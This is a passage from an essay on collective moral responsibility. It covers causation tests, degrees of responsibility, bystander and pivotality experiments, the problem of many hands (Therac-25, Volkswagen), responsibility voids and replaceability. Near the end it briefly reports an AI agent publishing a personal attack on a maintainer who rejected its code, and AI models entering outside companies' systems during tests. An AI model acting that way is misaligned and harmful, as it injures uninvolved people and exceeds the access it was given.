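Under majority rule, the votes of one director, Anna, and any five colleagues who voted with her were enough to release the model. Without Anna's vote, the other five would not have been enough. Her vote was therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, and so it was a cause of the release. The same reasoning applies to each of the other ten. The clemency case is even simpler, because the governor's refusal and the board's refusal were each sufficient alone.

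The set of conditions has to be complete. In an example philosophers often use, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Billy's throw doesn't count as a cause, because his rock could break the bottle only if the bottle was still there when the rock arrived, and it wasn't. If the set left out that condition, his throw would seem sufficient, and he would wrongly count as a cause.

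Showing that every vote was a cause doesn't show that every vote was wrong. Parfit argued that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. In one example, which builds on Jonathan Glover's story about bandits who steal beans, he imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on the machine attached to one victim, who ends up in agony. No single turn makes a difference that the victim can feel. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on every machine. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer now makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

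Surely the torturers are behaving no better than before. Defenders of the fixed-sum view can agree, because a thousandth of the suffering of a thousand people is still a great deal. But they would also have to accept that each torturer could become less guilty by recruiting more people to press buttons.

### Putting a number on it

The NESS test treats all causes alike. The directors' votes count as causes whether the result was 11 to 0 or 6 to 5, and many people feel that there is some difference between these cases. Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way to measure it. They define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

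1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the person's act decisive. If the act was not a cause at all, the degree is 0.

When the board votes 11 to 0, Anna's vote is not decisive. If five of her colleagues switched sides, the vote would be 6 to 5 and she could reverse it by switching too. So k is 5, and her degree of responsibility is 1/6. When the vote is 6 to 5, any member of the majority could have reversed it alone, so for each of them k is 0 and the degree is 1. The five who voted against release have a degree of 0. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) works through the same two votes as an election.

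The table extends the calculation to other results and compares it with equal shares of a fixed sum.

| Votes for release, out of 11 | k | Degree for each supporter | Supporters' degrees added up | Equal share of a fixed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| 7 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 | 1/7 |
| 9 | 3 | 1/4 | 2.25 | 1/9 |
| 11 | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 | 1/11 |

Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility don't add up to one, so their account is not a version of the fixed-sum view. A person's degree falls only when the outcome has more support than it needs, not simply because more people take part. If 1,001 people vote and the result is 501 to 500, each member of the majority has a degree of 1. If all of them vote the same way, each has a degree of 1/501.

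Each director's degree of responsibility also depends on the board's voting rule. If the company required a unanimous vote, any director could have stopped the release, so each of the eleven would have a degree of 1 instead of 1/6, even though they had read the same warning and cast the same votes.

### Whether the number measures blame

Suppose the board is about to approve the release by 6 votes to 5, and Anna is one of the six. Her degree of responsibility will be 1. During a break she persuades a wavering colleague to change sides, so the vote becomes 7 to 4 and her degree falls to 1/2. If this degree measured blame, Anna could make herself less blameworthy for a dangerous release by recruiting more people to support it. But she seems more to blame, because she has both voted for the release and persuaded someone else to.

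The river example gives a similar result. If each factory dumped enough waste to kill all the fish, each owner's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If each dumped only half of what was needed, each owner's degree is 1. It would be strange to blame people more for dumping less. When Suzy breaks the bottle, her degree is also 1/2, because Billy threw a rock that never hit anything.

These objections would be serious if Chockler and Halpern had claimed to measure moral responsibility, but they say that their definitions deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives they had. In their example, President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but to judge whether he acted wrongly, one would also have to consider what else he could have done and what would have followed. Chockler's later survey, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification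 and Beyond* (2016), describes the measure as capturing differences in how critical causes are. This is a good description, because the measure captures how close someone's act came to being decisive, which is a kind of causal importance.

They measure blame separately, taking into account what a person knew. A doctor may be fully responsible, in their sense, for a patient's death from a drug, but not to blame if he had no idea that it was dangerous. A person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility they could expect to have, given what they knew or should have known before acting. Suppose that Anna votes for release before she knows how anyone else will vote, and thinks that release is equally likely to pass by 6 to 5 or 11 to 0. Her degree of responsibility would be 1 in the first case and 1/6 in the second, so her degree of blame is halfway between them, or about 0.58.

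This is an improvement, since Anna can't lower her blame by luck, but it is still an average of how decisive she might be. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of them knows whose. The prisoner dies, and each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10. If the prisoner is innocent and the marksmen know it, 1/10 is the right figure for the chance that a given marksman killed him, but it is far too low as a measure of how badly each of them behaved.

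Whether a person's vote is decisive affects how much blame she deserves. Someone who knows that her vote will settle the question has more control over what happens and an especially strong reason to get it right. A director who votes for a dangerous release when she could have stopped it alone passes up an opportunity that a director in an 11 to 0 vote never had. But the second director isn't innocent just because his vote wasn't decisive. Voting against would have required little sacrifice, and he usually can't be sure that nobody else is waiting for someone to object first.

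### How people feel and behave in groups

The fixed-sum view comes so naturally, even if the philosophers who reject it are right, partly because people in groups may feel and act as though they were less responsible.

The best-known evidence comes from John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 paper, *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They put New York University students in separate rooms and had them discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. Another student, whose voice was a recording, mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and pleading for help. Some participants believed they were alone with him on the intercom, while others believed that either one or four other students were also listening. The microphones worked one at a time, so participants couldn't find out whether anyone else had gone for help.

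Among those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62% with one other listener and 31% with four. Everyone who believed they were alone eventually reported the emergency, but only 62% of those in the largest group ever did. When Darley and Latané asked them afterwards, participants said the other listeners had not affected what they did.

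In *Would I Be Helped?*, however, Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) found that somebody was more likely to help in a public conflict when more bystanders were present. They watched security-camera footage of 219 arguments and fights in public places in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England. In about nine out of ten, at least one bystander stepped in, for example by holding back an aggressor or comforting a victim, and usually several did.

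The two findings can be reconciled because Darley and Latané measured how likely each person was to help, while Philpot and colleagues mostly counted whether anyone did. If five listeners had each acted independently with a 31% probability of helping, the chance that at least one would help before the seizure ended would have been 84%, almost the same as with a single listener. With two listeners at 62% each, it would have been 86%. It therefore doesn't follow from Darley and Latané's results that a victim is worse off in a crowd. Bystanders in the street can also see one another and what is happening, and footage doesn't show how responsible they felt. The camera study does rule out the idea that groups generally stand by and do nothing.

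A board approving a dangerous release is in a different position from bystanders, because one helper is enough to save a victim but one objection is not enough to stop the release. An experiment by Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, is much closer to the board's situation. They offered 252 people, mostly students in Bonn, ten euros each if they agreed to the killing of a healthy young mouse. Participants had read a description of how the mouse would die and watched a video of the process. If they refused, the mouse would live and they would get nothing. (Only afterwards did they learn that the mice came from laboratories that had no use for them and would otherwise have killed all of them.)

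Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. Others decided in groups of eight, with eight mice. Each person could take ten euros or refuse, without knowing what the others were doing. If even one person took the money, all eight mice would die. In the groups, 58.6% of people took the money, and all the mice died.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a charity donation at stake instead of mice. Participants could keep ten euros or have fifteen go to a charity for children with cancer. When people decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where one person keeping the money cancelled the whole group's donation, 58.3% kept it, and no group donated anything. In another version, people decided one after another and could see what earlier members had chosen. In that version 72.1% kept the money, largely because almost nobody gave it up once someone else had cancelled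 the donation. Only two of thirty groups donated.

Falk and colleagues also asked participants how likely it was that everyone else in their group would refuse the money, the only case in which their own choice would decide the result. People who thought this unlikely were much more willing to take the money. Someone who cares only about consequences would behave this way. Let p be the chance that her choice is decisive. If she refuses, she gives up ten euros for certain and saves the mice with probability p, so she will refuse only if saving them is worth more than 1/p times ten euros to her. That threshold is ten euros when she decides alone and forty when p is a quarter.

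Participants, if anything, overestimated their influence. Given how people chose in the charity experiment, the chance that seven randomly chosen others would all give up the money was 0.22%. Many of those who took it therefore correctly believed that refusing would almost certainly save nothing, and they may not have been deceiving themselves about their responsibility. But in both experiments, about 18% of those who thought they had no chance of being decisive refused the money anyway.

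### Whom other people blame

These experiments tested how people behave when they act with others, while *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested whom the victims blame. In each group of four, one player could divide twenty points equally, with five each, or unfairly, with nine each for himself and a second player and one each for the other two. He could also let the second player choose, who gained just as much from the unfair division. One of the two losers could then give up one point to take away up to seven points from the others.

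When the first player chose the unfair division himself, he lost 4.27 points on average. When he handed over the choice and the second player chose unfairly, he lost only 1.31 points, while the second player lost 3.96. Many participants seem to have expected this, since 56% handed over the choice when punishment was possible, but only 17% did when it wasn't. Handing the choice to a computerised die that might pick the unfair division protected the first player less, and he lost 2.98 points.

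The losers punished almost as if they believed the fixed-sum view. The first two players together lost about as many points when the first player chose (5.02) as when he handed over the choice (5.27), and the losers mainly changed how they split the punishment between the two. The rules may partly explain this, since a person with seven points to assign has to divide them. But Bartling and Fischbacher also found that punishment followed each player's share in making the unfair outcome more likely, and that this share explained punishment better than unequal payoffs or bad intentions did.

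Having someone else announce a decision does not always reduce the blame placed on the decision-maker. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had some decision-makers announce an unfair division through a spokesperson. Recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily than when the decision-maker announced it. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to the way the spokespersons delivered the message.

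Blame can even shift to someone who had no power to prevent the unfairness. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl 2013) describes a version of the game in which the second player could choose only between two unfair divisions. The first player was still punished less for passing the choice on than for choosing directly, and the second player was punished more. Passing the choice on made a fair result impossible, so if punishment were a reliable guide to responsibility, the first player would have become less responsible by removing the only fair option.

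### Why feeling less responsible isn't the same as being so

Feelings are no better as a guide. The students who heard a stranger choking were equally able to open the door and walk down the corridor whether or not they thought others were listening. Believing that others were listening only made it seem more likely that someone else had already gone. Evidence that someone else has gone can be a good reason to do less, because a victim needs only one person to call an ambulance. The participants had no such evidence, and going to check would have taken almost no effort.

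In the mouse experiment, everyone who took the money did so freely, knew what it would do to the mice, and made a choice that guaranteed all eight would die. Each choice was a cause of the deaths under the NESS test, because it was sufficient to bring them about. Being in a group made it less likely that refusing would save the mice, and someone who thinks that only consequences matter may conclude that taking the money was not wrong. But that conclusion needs a moral defense, and the fact that people find it easier to take the money in a group does not provide one.

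How responsible people feel does not settle how responsible they are. If it did, a company could make any release blameless by enlarging its board until no member felt responsible, or by splitting the safety review into so many parts that each reviewer assumed someone else was making the real decision. The patient in the hospital would still have died, and her family would be entitled to the same answers from the people who voted.

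The experiments may support a partial excuse in some cases. Darley and Latané noticed that many of the students who had not gone for help were upset. Some had trembling hands, and they asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Someone who freezes for a few minutes in a confusing emergency deserves less blame than someone who doesn't care. The directors have little claim to this excuse, since they had a written warning and time to discuss it, and any of them could have asked the other ten whether anyone had dealt with it.

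## When an organisation is at fault but no member seems to be

The eleven directors in the hospital example all read the safety team's warning and voted for release anyway, so it's easy to find someone to blame. But an organisation can also do serious harm when each of its members seems to have a good excuse. The tester ran the tests on her list, her manager trusted her, and the board trusted the manager. It can then seem that the organisation did wrong even though none of its members did.

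### From government offices to software companies

Thompson (1980), a political theorist, named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He pointed out that so many officials contribute to a government policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to say which of them is responsible for it. He thought the two usual responses distort what responsibility means. One blames whoever is at the top, even if she knew nothing about the decision. The other blames the government as a whole, which treats an official who pushed a bad policy no differently from one who fought it. Thompson thought individuals could still be responsible, and preferred to judge officials one at a time by asking what each contributed and whether they acted freely and knew what they were doing.

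Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in a 1996 essay, in which she warned that people were ceasing to answer for harm done with computers. She described four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies them to machine learning.

One of the barriers is the problem of many hands. Nobody in a software company makes all the decisions, different teams write different parts of a program, and the program depends on other companies' code and hardware. Another is the habit of calling errors "bugs", as though they were natural hazards. A third is using the computer as a scapegoat, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The last is ownership without liability, where companies claim software as their property but make customers accept terms that deny responsibility for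 what it does.

Machine learning makes it easier to excuse errors as inevitable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that tests suggest will be right 94% of the time. Its developers can describe any wrong diagnosis as one of the six in a hundred they expected. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why they thought 94% was good enough or, if the accuracy later fell, why nobody noticed.

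### How the barriers worked in the Therac-25 accidents

Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, uses the Therac-25 overdoses to explain Nissenbaum's barriers. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, made the machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that one programmer wrote its software over several years, starting from code for an older machine. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate safety circuits and mechanical locks. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on the software. In its 1983 safety analysis, the company left out programming errors. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without giving any reason for the figure.

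The first overdose happened in June 1985, at a clinic in Georgia. The patient told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. In July the machine overdosed a patient in Hamilton, Ontario. AECL blamed a faulty switch, modified it and told users that the machine was now safer. In February 1986, after a clinic in Yakima, Washington, had reported a possible overdose, AECL wrote back that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents. It already knew about Hamilton, and the patient in Georgia had sued it four months earlier. In March, after an overdose in Tyler, Texas, AECL gave the hospital there the same answer and suggested an electrical fault. The hospital found no such fault and started using the machine again on 7 April, and the machine overdosed another patient four days later.

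Whoever at AECL wrote to the Yakima hospital may never have heard of the accidents in Hamilton and Georgia. Even AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 reused some of the Therac-20's code. Such ignorance might excuse the letter writer, but then we should ask whose job it was to collect accident reports and pass them on to the people who answered hospitals' questions.

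Most early accounts blamed the Therac-25 accidents on a software error and, as Leveson and Turner complain, stopped there. The Therac-20 contained the same error that led to the deaths in Tyler, but its hardware locks kept the error from injuring anyone. Any programmer might have made that error, and blaming it alone hides the decision to leave the locks out of the Therac-25.

AECL first insisted that an overdose was impossible, and people later blamed the software. Both views drew attention away from the people who had chosen to trust the software with patients' safety.

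Ownership without liability fits the case less well, since AECL did face lawsuits. But AECL claimed its software design as proprietary, and the lawyers in one case could not get any information from the company about the programmer, who had left in 1986. The parties settled before the programmer gave evidence, and a settlement can compensate a patient without explaining why the machine hurt her.

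Leveson and Turner did not set out to blame anyone, and they warn that naming a single cause for an accident is usually a serious mistake. That doesn't mean nobody was to blame. Someone approved a safety analysis that ignored software errors, and someone told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. Leveson and Turner could learn little about how those decisions were made because they had no detailed information about AECL's management or quality control.

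### When there may be nobody to find

Other philosophers use "many hands" to mean more than difficulty in finding the people responsible. *Moral responsibility and the problem of many hands* (van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart, 2015; quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews) defines the problem as a responsibility void, in which we can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but not any individual. Better records would have helped to identify the people at AECL who made the decisions, but they would not help to find a responsible individual if there were none.

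Some writers think a void can be partial. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, discusses cases such as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, in which several individuals were responsible but their combined responsibility seems too small for the damage. The idea of a partial void resembles the fixed-sum view, because it assumes that a harm comes with an amount of responsibility that somebody has to carry. But a few minor faults can together cause a terrible harm, and then there may be no missing blame to account for.

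### A board that releases a model most of its members oppose

The best-known argument for complete voids is based on how committees vote. Suppose a company's three-person board decides whether to release an AI model. Its rule is to release a model if, and only if, both the tests and the safeguards are adequate. The board votes on each question separately.

| Member | Were the tests adequate? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Should we release it? |
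|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | Yes | No | No |
| Lena | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Both questions pass two to one, so the company releases the model. If the board had voted directly on the release, it would have lost two to one. Suppose the safeguards fail and criminals use the model to rob thousands of people. Maya can plead an honest mistake, while Tom and Lena can point out that they thought the company should not release the model.

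Christian List and Philip Pettit made this pattern, known as the discursive dilemma, central to their 2011 book *Group Agency*. They argue that a group that wants to act for consistent reasons can't simply adopt the majority view on every question. Most members of this board think the tests were adequate, most think the safeguards are adequate, and most oppose the release. Under the company's rule, those three views contradict one another, so the board has to overrule the majority on at least one question. It concludes that release is acceptable, a view only Maya holds.

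List and Pettit conclude that a group can have views of its own. If it can also understand moral considerations and control what it does, they think it can be responsible in its own right, in addition to any members at fault. One practical reason to hold groups responsible, they argue, is that if we could blame only individuals, people could set up organisations that do harm while giving everyone inside an excuse.

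But the three members may be partly to blame. Maya and Lena both judged the safeguards adequate, and they were wrong. If they ignored evidence that Tom took seriously, they are to blame for that. Even if their mistake was reasonable, the board went ahead with a release that two of its three members thought unsafe. Any of them could have asked the others what they thought of the release as a whole. Someone also wrote the rule that made them vote on each question separately, and all three agreed to work under it. It is easy to foresee that, under such a rule, the board will sometimes fail to give a warning that most of its members would have given.

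This objection weakens the argument that the company must be responsible because no person is. It doesn't refute List and Pettit, because the company could be responsible along with the people who designed or accepted its procedure. To get a case where no person is responsible, we would have to add that the members voted by secret ballot without any chance to talk, and that sensible people had adopted the procedure years earlier for good reasons. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame then, but the company would still owe the victims an explanation and have a duty to repair the harm.

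### What the proofs about voids establish

Tom could also have stopped the release by voting that the tests were inadequate, even though he thought they were fine. The board would then have found the tests inadequate by two votes to one. Lena could have done the same by voting against the safeguards. So whether the board example contains a void depends partly on whether it was reasonable to expect either of them to vote insincerely.

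Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, think that it was. On their account, people are responsible for an outcome if they can act on their own judgement, if their action was a cause of it by the NESS test, and if they had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute. Tom and Lena meet all three conditions, so there is no void. Pettit's argument depends on a moral rule against insincere voting. Duijf and Van De Putte, in *The problem of no hands*, agree that there is no void in this example if members may vote insincerely, but they prove that some other ways of voting on criteria can still produce one. They also prove that such voids can't arise under a monotonic rule, meaning that an extra favourable finding never turns a decision to release into a decision not to. Any sensible rule for releasing a model would be monotonic.

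Insincere voting is a bad way to run a safety review, even if it closes the void. If Tom condemns tests he thinks are fine, the company may spend three months improving them without fixing the weak safeguards. Letting him object openly to the release would be better.

Braham and van Hees also give an example of a void that has nothing to do with committees. Two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and each friend goes to a different one. Neither is responsible for their failure to meet, because the other place was just as likely to be wrong. (One might blame them for forgetting to settle on a place, but that was an earlier mistake.)

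Braham and van Hees's main theorem is that any procedure that can never produce a void either lets one person dictate the outcome or can leave people responsible for different features of it, which they call fragmentation. In their example, a hiring committee's votes split equally among Ben and Alice, who are theorists, and Charlie, who is an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. A member who voted for Alice is responsible for the hiring of a theorist but not for the hiring of a man, and the reverse is true of a member who voted for Charlie.

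The theorem assumes that people know the relevant facts about their situation, that all their options are reasonable, and that any feature of an outcome could matter. It shows only that some possible decision under the procedure would lead to a void or to fragmentation, not that every decision would. Braham and van Hees accept fragmentation in order to avoid both voids and dictators, though they worry that it makes it easier for people to argue about who is responsible for what. Fragmentation seems a minor drawback, because an engineer who designed a poor fraud test and a director who ignored its results did different things, and we should expect them to answer for different things.

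Jiang and Naumov use a stricter standard, which holds people responsible only if they could have prevented the outcome by themselves. By that standard, nobody on the release board is responsible if all three vote at once. Voting in turn can close this gap. If Maya votes first, then Tom, then Lena, Lena will know that the tests have passed and that the vote on the safeguards is tied. She can stop the release, so she alone is responsible. If Lena and Tom swap places, only Tom is responsible. It is hard to believe that voting order could decide who deserves the blame, so this result is more useful for designing procedures than for judging people. Designers will still find it hard to apply to large groups, since Jiang and Naumov prove that checking a procedure for gaps belongs to a class of problems for which computer scientists don't expect to find an efficient general method.

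In a companion paper, *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), Jiang and Naumov look for someone to hold responsible for the gap itself. Suppose nobody reviews a paper submitted to a conference. If the conference had assigned it to a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible. If it had no reviewer, the chair, who should have assigned one, is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. There can be further levels, for example if the chair was ill and nobody had appointed a substitute. They prove that when each person acts once, in a fixed order and knowing all the earlier choices, someone is always responsible at some level, and the number of levels needed is never greater than the number of people.

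This makes the objection about the release board more precise, because it directs attention to whoever could have made sure somebody was in charge. Real organisations don't match the assumptions very well, though, because their members act repeatedly and often don't know what their colleagues have done.

### Holding everyone responsible without fault

In a 2016 paper on what he calls faultless responsibility, Luciano Floridi proposed a much simpler way to avoid voids. He was concerned with harms that a network of people and machines produces through many small acts, none of them wrong by itself. He would, by default, hold every contributing node in the network fully responsible, whatever it intended. He borrowed the idea partly from strict liability, the legal rule under which some people must pay for harm even if they were careful. If everyone knows the rule in advance, they have a reason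 to watch what the rest of the network is doing.

The main objection to this proposal is that it's unfair. The engineer who improved the way a model formats dates would be as responsible for a patient's death as the director who ignored the safety team's warning, even though the engineer had no idea the release was dangerous and no power to stop it. The proposal might not even make people more careful, because someone who takes every precaution would be just as responsible as someone who takes none.

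Floridi's proposal is much less unfair if it distributes answerability and a duty to repair rather than blame. We can fairly ask the engineer to explain what she worked on, and perhaps to help fix the model, but we can't fairly punish her. Even the duty to repair should fall more heavily on people with the power and money to act, as it would be pointless to expect as much from her as from the company's chief executive.

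### How courts found individuals at Volkswagen

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The head of its American business told Congress that a couple of software engineers had done it, but many departments had worked on the cars over several years. Braham and van Hees mention the scandal as a case where a responsibility void would let guilty managers escape blame.

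Courts did punish individuals. In 2017 an American judge sentenced James Liang, an engineer who had admitted helping to develop the software, to 40 months in prison. Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had admitted his part in deceiving regulators, got seven years. In May 2025 a German court convicted four more former managers and engineers of fraud and gave two of them prison sentences. The company had also pleaded guilty in the United States and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, so punishing the organisation did not stop courts from punishing people in it.

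But the German verdicts took almost ten years, and the courts may not have convicted everyone who was responsible. The trial of Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, who denies wrongdoing, began in 2024 and soon stopped because of his health. Volkswagen was also an easier case than the release board or the Therac-25. Nobody writes software that cheats on a test by accident, so somebody must have known what it was for. When an organisation does harm through carelessness, the evidence of what anyone knew may be less clear.

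### Many hands in AI supply chains

The people who contribute to a harm involving AI often work for different organisations, so no single employer has all the records or can tell everyone what to do. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed interviews with 27 AI professionals, of whom thirteen had technical backgrounds, seven had legal ones, and seven worked on AI's place in society. The interviewees described responsibility becoming diluted within and between companies. One machine-learning engineer imagined Boeing blaming a supplier for a failure and thought AI developers could do the same, saying "I am just using someone else's component". Another engineer said that you can trace a problem in ordinary software to a particular line of code, but that in AI it's difficult to point at anyone.

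In their interviews, Nguyen and colleagues also found a more mundane problem that they had not found in the academic papers they reviewed, and it is much easier to fix than a responsibility void. Professional bodies have published ethical guidelines, but many people who build AI systems don't know about them or have never had to use them.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that some arrangements of people, machines and institutions make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries. Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful. They admit it's difficult to trace a harm through a system built on other people's models, but consider this a technical problem that researchers can solve. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Nguyen and colleagues claim only that effort fails while the arrangement stays the same. Someone who could change it and doesn't may be responsible for the result.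 The interviews are better evidence of how professionals see their situation than of how often responsibility is really missing. The researchers recruited people through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and caution that the number of passages on a theme doesn't measure how common the problem is.

In one of their own examples, an AI agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source system, published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer after the agent's proposed code was rejected. For more than a week, nobody could identify the agent's operator. That made it hard to hold anyone accountable, even though the operator existed. OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability throughout the supply chain, which is a modern case of Nissenbaum's ownership without liability. Such a disclaimer can affect who has to pay, but it can't settle whether the people who wrote it behaved well.

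According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart describe groups that have no common aim but that we can still reasonably expect to organise themselves to avoid harm. In an AI supply chain, the developer, the deployer and the contractors who test a model are often such a group. If each knows that the others may be leaving something unchecked, they should agree on who will check it, and they can be to blame if they don't.

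This bears on a series of incidents in 2026, in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside companies' systems during tests. The incidents were blamed on how an evaluation contractor had configured the tests. A contractor is responsible for setting up a test wrongly, but the developer may be responsible too. The developer decides to have the model tested, chooses the tester, and is usually in the best position to know what the model can do. It can also demand proof that the test is isolated before handing over access. Hiring specialists is often a sensible way to take care, because they may know more about testing than the developer, but the developer still has to check the precautions that protect outsiders.

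When several developers use the same contractor, each may assume that another client has already checked the contractor's work. A developer that wants to accept its share of responsibility should therefore explain what it checked and what it accepted without checking, as well as what the contractor got wrong. The outside companies can fairly demand that explanation from the developer itself, because its model entered their systems.

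## The defence that someone else would have built it

A developer can also argue that the harm would have happened without it, because a competitor would have built the same model. An engineer can likewise argue that if she refused the work, someone else would do it. Both conclude that refusing would prevent no harm, so doing the work isn't wrong. If this argument succeeds, it is a justification rather than an excuse, because it shows that doing the work wasn't wrong.

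The directors who voted 11 to 0 had a similar defence, but all of them had acted. A replacement acts only if the first person refuses, which makes it hard to deny that the first person caused the harm. If Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle while Billy stands by, ready to throw if she doesn't, her rock still broke it, so the argument has to show that throwing it wasn't wrong.

### Making a small difference and making none

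The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in a 1975 paper, which a Polish journal later published as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His main example is a scientist who is considering a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist would prefer his country not to do such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover thought this argument was difficult to answer, but also that it would defend almost anything, since there is always somebody willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer.

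He separated the scientist's argument from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Someone who says that her donation to famine relief is tiny compared with the need admits that it does some good. If it saves one person from starving, that matters just as much when millions of others are hungry.

Some contributions really are tiny. Glover illustrated these with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later they want to do it again, but some of them have moral doubts. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, yet each bandit claims that he has harmed nobody. Glover argued that if a hundred acts, each too small to notice, together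 do noticeable harm, each has done a hundredth of that harm.

In Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), class notes on the paper, one student objected that everyone in Los Angeles adds a little to the polluted air, but a very small share of the harm might not be enough to make anyone's driving wrong. Another replied that Glover may only have wanted to show that we cause harm more often than we think.

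Neither answer deals with the weapons scientist. Dividing up the harm shows what is wrong with taking a bean that would otherwise have stayed on the plate, but the scientist is more like a bandit who knows that another is waiting to take any bean he leaves.

### What consequentialists accept

Consequentialists judge acts only by their outcomes, so they have to accept the argument when its factual claims are true, as Glover did. If taking the job makes nothing worse, including through its side effects, taking it isn't wrong.

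He didn't think it helped to ask what would happen if everybody did the same, because the answer depends on how we describe the act, a point he took from the philosopher David Lyons. If all biologists worked on weapons, the result would be terrible. But the scientist is, more specifically, taking a weapons job that an equally good biologist would otherwise take. If everyone in that position did so, there would be no more weapons than before.

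Glover thought arguments from side effects were more promising. A scientist who refuses a job in weapons research can look for useful research instead, whereas the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works as slowly as he can, he will have to deceive people every day, and he may find it hard to keep this habit out of the rest of his life. Refusals to do a certain kind of work might also spread, just as when some people stop buying a currency, others lose confidence in it and stop too.

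But side effects may not always favour refusing. Glover imagined a scientist with little influence, a large family to support and almost no chance of finding other work. For him, the side effects might favour taking the job.

### Whether taking part matters in itself

Other philosophers think it matters what we do ourselves, even when refusing would not improve the outcome. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) retells the best-known example, which comes from Bernard Williams. A chemical weapons factory offers a job to George, who morally opposes such weapons. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work with far more zeal. George would therefore do some good by accepting, which Glover's scientist could not claim. Williams still thought that George had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would violate his deepest commitments.

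In another of Williams's examples, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. They offer to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought Jim probably should, but that utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, make the decision look too easy.

Glover called this concern about one's own part in a wrong "Solzhenitsyn's principle". In his Nobel lecture, the Russian novelist said that a brave person refuses to take part in lies, even if the lies go on to rule the world without his help. Glover admired Solzhenitsyn but thought that people confuse judging a person with judging an act. If Jim refused because he couldn't bring himself to shoot, we would see a good trait that influenced him too much. If he refused because he had read that he should protect his integrity, even if that meant losing nineteen lives he could have saved, we would think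 he was too concerned with his own virtue.

This is a good reply in Jim's case, where nineteen people die if he refuses. It is weaker when refusing harms nobody. Another reason to care about taking part, which has little to do with keeping one's hands clean, is that victims have a complaint against the people who harm them. Suppose the man who emptied the retired teacher's savings account could prove that another fraudster was going to do it the next morning. She might be no worse off, but he still robbed her, and it would be odd if she had to withdraw her complaint. A consequentialist can correctly reply that her resentment, though natural, doesn't show that his refusal would have helped her, but people who reject consequentialism think he should have refused anyway.

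### When a harmful job might still be the better choice

MacAskill uses replaceability to defend some jobs that many people consider unethical. He imagines Sophie, an altruistic graduate who could earn more as an engineer at a petrochemical company than anywhere else. If she turns the job down, another engineer will take it and the company will emit about the same amount of carbon dioxide. If she accepts, she will give much of her salary to very effective charities, and she may find ways to cut emissions that a typical engineer wouldn't look for. Her taking the job therefore makes some people much better off without making anyone worse off.

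Sometimes a person's choice changes who suffers. A trader who speculates on wheat, for example, may harm different people than her replacement would have. If she does at least as much harm as the replacement, MacAskill accepts her choice only if the harm is an unintended side effect and the good she does is much greater than the harm. It would not be right to do something that killed 100 civilians in order to save 101 others. He also excludes careers he calls reprehensible, such as working as a hit man, a concentration camp guard or a child trafficker. The moral objections to these careers don't depend only on consequences and are much stronger than the objections to working for an oil company.

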